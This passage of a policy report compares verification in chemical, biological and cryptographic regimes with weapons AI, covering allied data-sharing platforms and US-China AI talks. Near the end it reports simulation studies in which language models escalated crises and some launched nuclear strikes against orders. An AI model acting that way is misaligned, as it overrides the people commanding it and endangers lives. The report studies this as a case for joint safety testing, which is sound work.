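Nuclear inspectors mostly visit specialised plants. Chemistry, biology and cryptography are more like AI than nuclear technology is, because companies and universities use much of the same knowledge as armed forces, usually for peaceful purposes. International inspectors have visited private chemical plants since 1997, but nobody inspects biological laboratories for weapons work. Cryptographers publish most of what they find, although two AI companies recently withheld some important results.

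### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The negotiators could not simply ban dangerous chemicals, because some have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol is a starting material for mustard gas and an ingredient in ballpoint ink, and factories make plastics with phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War. The treaty therefore counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose.

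Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the treaty also lists the chemicals that matter most. Companies that make or use more than a set amount of them report to their own government, which informs the OPCW. Inspectors then visit at a few days' notice, compare the company's records with its equipment, and look for signs of undeclared nerve or mustard agents. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, and the OPCW normally visits around 240 a year. That averages about one visit per plant every twenty years, though inspectors visit higher-risk plants more often.

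If the inspectors take a sample, they can analyse it on site with an instrument in "blinded" mode. The instrument compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so the inspectors do not learn the company's recipe. This resembles the information barriers that scientists designed for nuclear warheads, but inspectors already use it in ordinary factories.

#### How trial inspections led to managed access

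In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Chemical companies worried that inspectors would steal their production methods, and defence ministries had similar fears about their bases. From 1988, governments and companies held dozens of trial inspections, many of them at working plants, to find out what inspectors would learn. Britain also rehearsed short-notice inspections at its military sites. Hosts found that they could cover a machine or lock away papers and still answer the inspectors' question.

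The negotiators wrote these techniques into the treaty as managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question being checked. In the most intrusive kind of inspection, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, as long as the inspectors choose which ones.

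A host that hides something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying with the treaty. For example, it might cover a reactor vessel but let them take samples from the pipe leading out of it.

The OPCW also has to keep what its inspectors see confidential. Staff sign secrecy agreements and may read only the files they need for their work. If a staff member leaks a company's secrets, the OPCW can discipline them and lift their legal immunity. A special commission settles disputes between states over leaks.

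American chemical companies also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. Members had agreed to stop trading some listed chemicals with countries outside it, and the industry's association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in sales. The estimate came from a lobby, but it probably helped persuade the US Senate, which approved the treaty in April 1997, a few days before it took effect.

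#### The inspection nobody has asked for

Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or undeclared. The inspectors have to give only 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might reveal its intelligence sources, and its rival might demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could present the result as proof of innocence. Britain did not request one in 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. It blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to confirm which chemical was used. The agent belonged to a family called Novichok,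 which members did not add to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals until the following year.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Routine inspections provide good evidence that ordinary companies are not making weapons, but much weaker evidence that a government is not hiding its own programme. A treaty on weapons AI would have the same difficulty, and investigators would also lack the kind of physical evidence that chemical weapons leave, such as traces in victims' blood.

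### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments thought the weapons had little military value and that inspection would be impractical. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

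The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

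British and American experts visited four sites of the Soviet organization Biopreparat in January 1991. Their hosts denied any weapons work, but the visitors saw test chambers for germ aerosols that made little sense in civilian research. So visits to a deceptive state can be useful, at least when a defector has already told the experts what to look for.

#### Visits that made the distrust worse

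In September 1992, after President Yeltsin had admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their biological sites to one another, starting with civilian sites and moving on to military ones. Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then went to Britain and the United States, where they chose to see plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

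The three governments never agreed on rules for the military visits. Russia wanted equal access to Western military laboratories, including some abroad, while its own main military laboratories stayed closed. By the middle of the decade the process had stopped. American drug companies had also learned from the visits that they could end up hosting a foreign government looking for accusations to make, which reportedly hardened their opposition to inspections.

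Unlike Biopreparat, Pfizer had nothing to do with a weapons programme, but a visit could not easily prove this. Vaynman and Volpe point out that some lethal agents with peaceful uses are microscopic, which makes civilian and military work hard to tell apart. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Its operator can sterilise the tank before visitors arrive and later rebuild a stock from a single vial, so counting stocks is much less useful for bacteria than for plutonium.

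#### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant sites, random visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. Drug companies had more to fear from the protocol than chemical companies did, because a firm may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a thief can grow a copy from a few living cells. A strain resembles a model's weights in this respect. American companies lobbied against random visits, although supporters of the protocol pointed out that managed access would apply and that drug regulators already inspected the same factories.

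In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. The American negotiator argued that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk and would still not catch a determined cheat. In September, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory made from commercial equipment, both for defensive research. Critics suspected that the government had wanted to keep inspectors away from such projects. Protecting commercial secrets was therefore only part of the reason the protocol collapsed, and perhaps a convenient reason to give in public.

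The American argument about cheating has some force, since the Soviet Union would have readily signed false declarations. But the protocol's supporters wanted random visits to make it riskier to use a civilian company as cover, and did not expect them to prove that a country was innocent. They also wanted a standing procedure for suspicious cases. The members have since had neither that deterrent nor such a procedure.

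#### Declarations and the current talks

The remaining measure is a yearly exchange of information, which members agreed on in 1986 and extended in 1991. Each member is supposed to describe its high-security laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. In recent years only about six in ten of the nearly 190 members have sent a declaration. Nobody checks the contents, and many members do not let the public read theirs.

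This record matters for the confidence-building measures that diplomats propose for AI. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas notes that some states in the talks on autonomous weapons insist that such measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others regard them as a goal in themselves. In biology, the measures were meant to support an existing treaty, yet a large minority of its members does not take part in them.

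Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to discuss compliance and verification again. The group works by consensus and missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The next review conference is due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", but gave few details. AI might detect suspicious patterns in trade or publications, but it would not resolve the disagreement between governments over who may enter which building, which ended the visits in the 1990s.

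### Voluntary review in cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments would learn from papers like theirs how to improve their own codes or attack American ones.

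Officials first tried to restrict cryptography under existing law. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the computer scientist George Davida received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act that forbade him to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. The government withdrew the order in 1978 after protests. By December 1980 the dispute had reached Congress, where the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) gave public cryptography its own chapter in a report that also covered secret patents and nuclear data.

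The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise, and a group of academics and officials recommended one in February 1981. Researchers would send the agency their papers before publication, and it could ask them to change or withhold something, but they were free to refuse. An advisory committee would hear disagreements. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

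The arrangement did less harm than he feared, though it probably also did less good than Inman hoped. Some researchers submitted papers, the NSA objected to few of them, and the practice gradually faded. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a reader who already had a copy passed it on, and it soon appeared on the internet. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) still listed NSA review of conference papers, along with review clauses in research contracts, among the causes of conflict between academics and the government.

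Some cryptographic secrets lasted much longer than others. IBM's engineers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders did not publish it until about 1990, so the secret lasted far longer than the one year that the Defense Science Board's task force had advised the Pentagon to count on. British government mathematicians secretly invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but academics found them independently within a few years.

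Secrecy also hid mistakes. ACM (1994), the American association of computer scientists, examined a White House plan for telephone encryption that would let police recover the keys. The NSA had designed the system and classified its cipher. That same year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested the equipment and found that users could block police access while keeping the encryption. The cipher survived later scrutiny, but outsiders could not have known which parts of the system were sound without testing them.

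### The disclosures of December 2026

AI companies now make discoveries of this kind, and how much they have shared has depended on what was at stake. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

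Anthropic was more careful in November with results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards meant to resist quantum computers. It showed them to the US government and to outside cryptographers before publishing them. The cryptographers had two weeks to review the results, and their assessment was published on the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks do, and advised everyone to continue adopting those standards.

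On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. Each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet today. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards.

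This caution is easy to defend. Replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and military radios takes years, and an attacker who learned the method could start using it at once. A replacement already exists, and secrecy gives defenders time to install it. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will take much longer. Neither company has said when it will publish the methods.

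Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On December 2, two days after Anthropic published its lattice results, US agencies warned of discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the warning referred to those results. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several common methods, without saying that anyone had weakened them. Bitcoin's price plunged. By December 5 a US official had told reporters that "People don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

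#### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The government may also have tried to stop some of the research. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that officials had been talking privately with the companies since the summer and had asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It was unclear whether all the companies complied. VandeHei approved of the government's approach but compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Wheatley (2026) added in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause.

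Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that outside experts and large technology companies opposed controls on the research. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that attacks by researchers make cryptography stronger. She also argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, a point the two companies cited in their statement. This argument is more plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, though it is also convenient for companies that want to continue their research.

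The 1981 agreement was at least public, so researchers knew what the NSA could ask for, and they could refuse and could turn to a committee. In 2026 outsiders cannot tell whether the agency made a request. They also cannot tell whether it might use the withheld weaknesses to read foreign messages until everyone has switched, which would give it a reason to prefer a long delay. CIRG urged AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. This would be a partial remedy, because even a list of failed attacks would help defenders decide which systems to trust.

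### Which of these conditions does weapons AI meet?

A nerve agent is the same molecule in every country, so chemical inspectors can use an instrument to detect it without learning anything else about the factory. Weapons AI has no forbidden substance to detect. The closest equivalent is a narrow fact that sealed records might establish, such as whether an operator approved an attack before the drone struck. Whether a model is meant for war is more like the question that the visitors to biological laboratories could not answer, because the same network can recognise lorries for a traffic authority or for an army.

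Managed access could transfer more easily to weapons AI. The owner of a drone fleet could cover the cameras and radios, let inspectors choose five hangars out of fifty, and show them only the software's fingerprint. Before negotiating, governments and companies could hold trial inspections at their own sites, as chemical companies did, to learn what this access reveals. But they would have to repeat the trials as the software changed.

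The incentives to join a treaty are much weaker for weapons AI than they were for chemical weapons. By the time the chemical treaty was ready, Washington and Moscow had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which they considered of limited use, whereas armed forces are now rushing to buy weapons AI. The chemical industry also had export sales to protect, while an AI company loses little if its government stays outside a treaty and may even win military contracts as a result. Governments could change that by refusing to buy AI from countries that reject inspections, but few would do so while the best models come from the United States and China, unless those two countries joined.

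Cryptography benefits from openness because rivals rely on many of the same algorithms. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a common cipher, every country has a reason to repair it. A flaw in one army's target-recognition model helps its enemies, so the army will keep it secret, even after repairing it if older versions are still in service. But an army loses little if its rival uses the same methods for testing models and making records hard to forge. Researchers could publish those methods as cryptographers publish ciphers, while each state keeps its own models, targets and test failures secret.

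## How do allies develop weapons AI together, and how open are they?

Allies rarely give each other the data or code behind their weapons AI. More often, one country lets another train models on its data without handing the data over, or use a finished system without seeing the code. Parliaments and the public mostly learn about the costs, the timetable and the disputes.

### Britain, Ukraine and Avengers AI Labs

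On August 24, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. Under the partnership, Britain would get access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform where Ukraine's defence ministry lets approved companies train models on images from the war. Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), but *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Britain was the first foreign country to use the platform.

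The platform holds more than 5 million frames, most of them from DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle. Labels mark the tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones in them. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes two common uses for models trained on these frames. In the first, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself during the final approach. In the second, an uncrewed system enters an area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Only the second could be an autonomous weapon system. It is one if its mission logic lets it attack without approval, which the ministry does not specify.

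The ministry also states that its own system, trained on this data, detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. That figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, since a system could find most tanks and also mistake many tractors for tanks. Russia can conclude that the system misses about 30 percent of targets but not which ones, so the ministry can publish the figure to attract partners at little risk.

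#### What a company can take away

Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for equipment that keeps working when the enemy jams radio links and satellite navigation. This matters for human control because an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot approve its attack. The drone then has to abandon the attack or continue without approval.

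More than 30 Ukrainian companies were already using the platform by then, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. Applicants must have no Russian owners, managers or businesses, and must not be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. The full criteria are in a government resolution of March 2026.

Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay so that it does not endanger soldiers who are still fighting. The delay makes the data less useful, because drone technology changes every six weeks on average, according to a 2025 UK government estimate. British companies work with the dataset inside a secure perimeter and cannot download it.

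But a trained model has to leave the perimeter before a drone can use it, and three developments tested on the platform are already in use at the front. The perimeter therefore protects the images better than what a model has learned from them. Researchers have shown that someone who probes a model can sometimes recover parts of its training data. Russian engineers could also extract the model from a crashed drone.

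The arrangement may also make British weapons reviews harder. Reviewers would want to know how many frames show snow, civilian cars or soldiers trying to surrender, and how often the labels are wrong. If Ukrainian staff had mislabelled one type of vehicle, British models would learn the same mistake. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence presents training "without direct access to sensitive databases" as an advantage of the platform. The restriction helps Ukraine's security, but a reviewer may need more access than a company does. The two governments have promised "joint assurance", meaning they will check the systems together, but left the practical arrangements for later.

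#### What parliaments and the public can see

The UK's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine is public. Each country keeps control of its own data, and the results go to other allies only if both agree. The declaration is not legally binding, so the British government did not have to put it before Parliament, as it must with treaties it intends to ratify. The broader 100-year partnership agreement behind it went through that procedure, and Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, ratified it. Members of both parliaments can still question ministers about the AI partnership, but they have less opportunity to delay or change a non-binding text.

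The UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, was fairly specific about pilot projects. One uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to protect British bases from "protestors and hostile actors". Voters therefore know enough to debate whether data from a war should be used to watch protesters at home, as they might well want to. They know less about targeting. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that an unnamed defence source had told Janes Britain was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions".

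Denmark joined the platform in November. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) describes the two countries' plans for joint development and a working group. The models are meant for both armed forces, but B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) notes that the Danish ministry's press release did not explain which military tasks the models would perform, or when.

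### The Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine shares its data on aerial targets more cautiously. In January 2026 it opened the Brave1 Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. The dataroom contains ordinary and thermal images of targets such as the Shahed, the attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers. Companies use the images to train interceptor drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* that the aim is for interceptors to detect, identify and destroy targets independently. Such interceptors would be autonomous weapon systems, though they would attack uncrewed aircraft.

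According to Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026), only Ukrainian companies that pass a security check may use the Dataroom, mainly because the data are so sensitive. More than 100 had access by June, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. So the platform has several times as many users as Avengers AI Labs had in September, but none are foreign except the company that helped to build it.

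Palantir, which also runs Maven for American forces, agreed in September 2025 to help Britain's armed forces speed up decisions and improve targeting, according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. A company that supplies more than one country's armed forces can carry experience from one to another even if no data crosses a border. Palantir's contracts may restrict this, but outsiders would find that hard to check.

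Apart from any concern about Russia, secrecy can help Ukraine bargain with its partners. Lawfare points out that a country's bargaining power depends on how it structures its deals, not only on how valuable its data are. A partner with its own copy of the 5 million frames would need Ukraine much less. By letting companies use the data without giving them a copy, Ukraine can keep asking for something in return, such as British research or help with weapons production.

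### AUKUS and the limits of licence-free trade

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS partnership in 2021. Its better-known part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, while Pillar II covers other military technology, including AI. The Pillar II partners have gone further than Ukraine by exchanging AI models.

In April 2023 the AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) held their first AI trial, at Upavon in southern England. Their drones and ground vehicles worked as a group to find and track military targets, including tanks. The three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. That is close to what joint development requires, because each country could see how another's model performed on the equipment it had brought. In a later trial in Australia, the partners subjected robotic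 vehicles to jamming and other electronic attacks to test whether the vehicles could still carry out their missions. They have also worked on common software for interpreting sounds from sonobuoys, the floating microphones that patrol aircraft drop to find submarines.

The governments published photographs and descriptions of the trials. The announcements named some of the vehicles at Upavon but did not include how often the models mistook one vehicle for another.

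American export controls slowed this cooperation. In December 2023 Congress allowed an exemption for Australia and Britain if their own controls were about as strict. Australia then made it a crime to pass certain military and dual-use technology without a permit to people from countries outside an approved list, even within Australia. Universities feared this would hamper work with foreign colleagues, and the final law exempts fundamental research. The American exemption took effect in September 2024. The Australian government expected it to cover about 70 percent of the American defence exports that had needed a licence under the main arms rules.

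So the three countries made it easier to share with one another partly by making it harder to share with everyone else. Several barriers also remain between them:

- The exemption covers only approved companies and organisations.
- Washington keeps a list of excluded technologies, which at the start included much missile technology and some countermeasures.
- American officials can mark classified information "NOFORN", which bars release to any foreigner.

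In 2007 the United States signed treaties with Britain and Australia to reduce the need for export licences, but its rules under those treaties excluded automatic target recognition for groups of autonomous systems. The Upavon trial closely fits that description. Governments can still approve such exchanges case by case, as they evidently did for Upavon, but a company cannot plan a product around permission for a single trial.

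### The F-35 and its source code

Eight other countries helped to pay for the F-35, an American fighter, but partners that want to change its software themselves will find it very hard. Buyers receive a finished version that runs, rather than the source code, which is the version engineers can read and edit.

Britain contributed about $2 billion to the F-35's development, more than any other foreign partner. In 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, warned American senators that Britain might not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate and modify it independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft, and Britain stayed in the programme. But in 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code and that the United States would write and distribute the upgrades.

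The United States has a strong case for keeping the F-35's code secret. The code could show an enemy how the aircraft finds targets and avoids radar, and each additional copy could be stolen. In 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor with roughly 50 employees. Partners can also change sides on particular questions. Turkey made hundreds of parts for the F-35 before the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, whose radar might have collected data useful for tracking the aircraft. Turkish engineers kept their knowledge of the F-35 even though Washington could stop deliveries.

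The partners argue for more openness because they depend on the United States. In March 2025, when relations between Washington and Europe were poor, European politicians and journalists asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 remotely with a "kill switch". The Pentagon denied that one exists. The buyers cannot fully verify this without the source code, and they depend on American updates and spare parts in any case.

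A compromise gives the partners control over data instead of code. The F-35 compares the signals it receives with files describing known radars and other threats, much as the Harpy does with its library. Britain and Australia prepare these files for their own aircraft at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida. They can therefore decide which threats their aircraft look for, but they cannot read the code that makes the comparison.

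The same division would be less useful for a neural network, because its source code may be short and fairly ordinary, and what it has learned is in the weights. A partner that wanted to adapt a target-recognition model would need the weights, some way of testing the result, and preferably the training data. Ukraine and the United States each keep the part that would be most useful to copy. Ukraine lets its partners train models on its data without giving them the data itself. The United States lets its partners supply some of the data for the F-35 but keeps the code.

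### Europe's joint fighters

France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) as a new fighter that would fly with uncrewed aircraft and share data with them, partly through AI. Its main companies, Dassault for France and Airbus for Germany and Spain, argued for years about leadership and intellectual property. Dassault did not want to give away knowledge gained from building earlier fighters, such as the Rafale. German politicians did not want to pay for an aircraft that German engineers could not modify without Dassault.

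The companies agreed on a contract for one design phase in late 2022, but they were quarrelling again in 2025. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France. France wanted one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Intellectual property was only one of the problems, but it made the others harder to solve.

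Britain, Italy and Japan have a competing project, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). When Japan developed a fighter from the American F-16 in the late 1980s, the United States withheld the source code for the flight controls, and Japanese engineers wrote their own. After that experience, Japan has insisted that it must be able to modify the GCAP aircraft freely. The three governments set up a joint agency and their companies formed a joint venture with equal shares, but in April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained that Britain was not fully sharing its technology and needed to break down "barriers of selfishness".

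FCAS was also the subject of unusually open discussion. In 2019 Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum on the responsible use of new technology in the project. The forum included academics and church representatives as well as engineers and officials, and it published papers on how humans could keep control of AI in the aircraft. Its work did not bind the governments, but it showed that a company can discuss human control in public without disclosing its designs.

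### More transparency, or a larger circle of insiders?

The table shows who can see what in each project.

| Project | Partners | Parliaments | Public | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers AI Labs | Can train on the images but not copy them | Can question ministers; the declaration needed no ratification | Size of the dataset, entry rules, some pilot projects | Public information and captured drones |
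| Brave1 Dataroom | Palantir supplies software; foreign developers have no access | Ukraine's can question the ministry | Types of data, number of companies | Public information and captured interceptors |
| AUKUS Pillar II | Some of one another's models and trial results | Export laws and budgets | That trials took place, with some of the equipment | Public information and whatever spies obtain |
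| F-35 | Finished software and their own threat files | Costs and contracts; the US Congress sees most | Audits of delays and faults | The same audits, and stolen files |
| FCAS and GCAP | What each company agrees to share | Budgets and, for GCAP, a treaty | Costs, quarrels and some papers on human control | Public information and whatever spies obtain |

Outsiders know a surprising amount about the F-35's faults. For years, American auditors and the Pentagon's testing office have published reports on its delays and defects, including problems with the software. The Dutch public can therefore read about faults in software whose source code the Dutch air force has never seen. American laws on spending and testing require this openness, and they would require similar reporting if the United States had built the aircraft alone.

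Joint development can make it harder for the public to get information. Allies usually share secrets on condition that the recipient will not release them without permission, so two governments may have to agree before either parliament sees a test report. Britain's freedom of information law lets officials withhold information that another state supplied in confidence, unless the public interest favours disclosure. American classification rules have long included a presumption that unauthorised disclosure of such information damages national security. A minister may also cite an ally's secrecy to avoid a question about a shared model.

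Supporters of joint development can reply that when more people have access to a system, more people can find its faults. An Australian team testing a British model has less reason to hide the model's failures than the British developers do, and it may know of conditions the developers never considered. This improves safety, and it could also improve weapons reviews if each country's lawyers saw the other's results. But these benefits depend on what the partners are allowed to inspect. A company that trains its model on Ukrainian frames it can't freely inspect will have trouble finding errors in the labels.

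Partners could also use their bargaining power on the public's behalf. The German parliament's budget committee must approve large defence contracts, and it attached conditions when it released money for FCAS in 2021. A committee with such powers could refuse to fund a shared targeting model until the governments had published which classes of target the model may propose and whether a person must approve each attack. Britain or Denmark could publish those rules for their own forces without Ukraine having to release any footage.

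## Could rival states develop weapons AI together in the open?

Rival states could probably share some methods for keeping weapons AI under control, but they are unlikely to build the weapons together. Even allies withhold code and data from one another, and in a war, a rival might use what it had learned. Cooperation can involve much less than building a shared weapon, and the table lists five forms from least to most demanding.

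| Form of cooperation | What rivals gain | What leaks | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging incident reports | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | That a system failed, and roughly how | Very little; each side can compare a report with what its own sensors saw |
| Testing safety and human control together | Better tests, and some idea of how the other side keeps control | Test methods, and which failures each side fears | That the results apply to systems in service |
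| Sharing safety devices | A rival less likely to attack by accident or without orders | How the device works, and perhaps part of the weapon around it | That the rival uses the device, and that the supplier hid nothing in it |
| Building defences jointly | Protection for both | Sensors, software and what they miss | That neither side uses the work to attack or keeps a better version for itself |
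| Placing development under one authority | No race | Nearly everything, to the authority's staff | That nobody develops weapons AI outside it |

### Incident reports and the US-China channel

Suppose a software fault makes a Chinese naval drone attack an American ship. The Chinese government would want to explain this before the United States retaliated, and the Americans would want to know whether to expect more attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to notify each other at once of nuclear accidents that might lead to war. Governments may have less time when AI is involved. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it.

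Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' accounts. The American account announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The Chinese account included a statement that AI must stay under human control, which echoes a narrower 2024 agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Lonergan points out that the new arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's work on AI, so they are confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

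Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

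These exchanges concern AI in general more than weapons. In May, CNAS (2026) suggested that the two leaders update the principles in the US-led declaration on military AI and have their armed forces work out the details in newly revived talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest, technical dialogue that excludes export controls. They want each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

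Warning another state about a malfunction can reveal a weakness. If China explained that its drone had attacked after losing its radio link, an enemy might try to cause the same fault by jamming the link. China could avoid this by reporting where the drone was and what it might do next, without giving the cause. The two sides also have different hopes for the talks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument is unlikely to encourage Chinese officials to speak freely.

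The channel also works only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. A state could also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. The other side could not check the software, but it could see whether the attacks stopped.

### Testing safety and human control together

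A country may benefit when its enemy's military systems stay under human control, even though in war it usually benefits if its enemy's weapons don't work. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of these systems, even though it does not trust those humans. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Americans had as much reason as Russians to want a person checking the system.

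Rivals could therefore jointly test how AI advises leaders in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models made military and foreign policy decisions for simulated countries. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later experiment with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Companies have since replaced these models, so the results may not hold for current ones, but anyone can repeat the tests. American and Chinese officers could run the same simulated crises on a public model that neither country uses in its forces, and try to agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour.

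Neither country would have to show the other its own model. Each would reveal some of its fears through the crises it proposed for the tests, much as the joint nuclear experiments of 1988 revealed how each side measured an explosion. But neither could tell from the joint tests whether the other had run them on its own model or fixed the faults it found.

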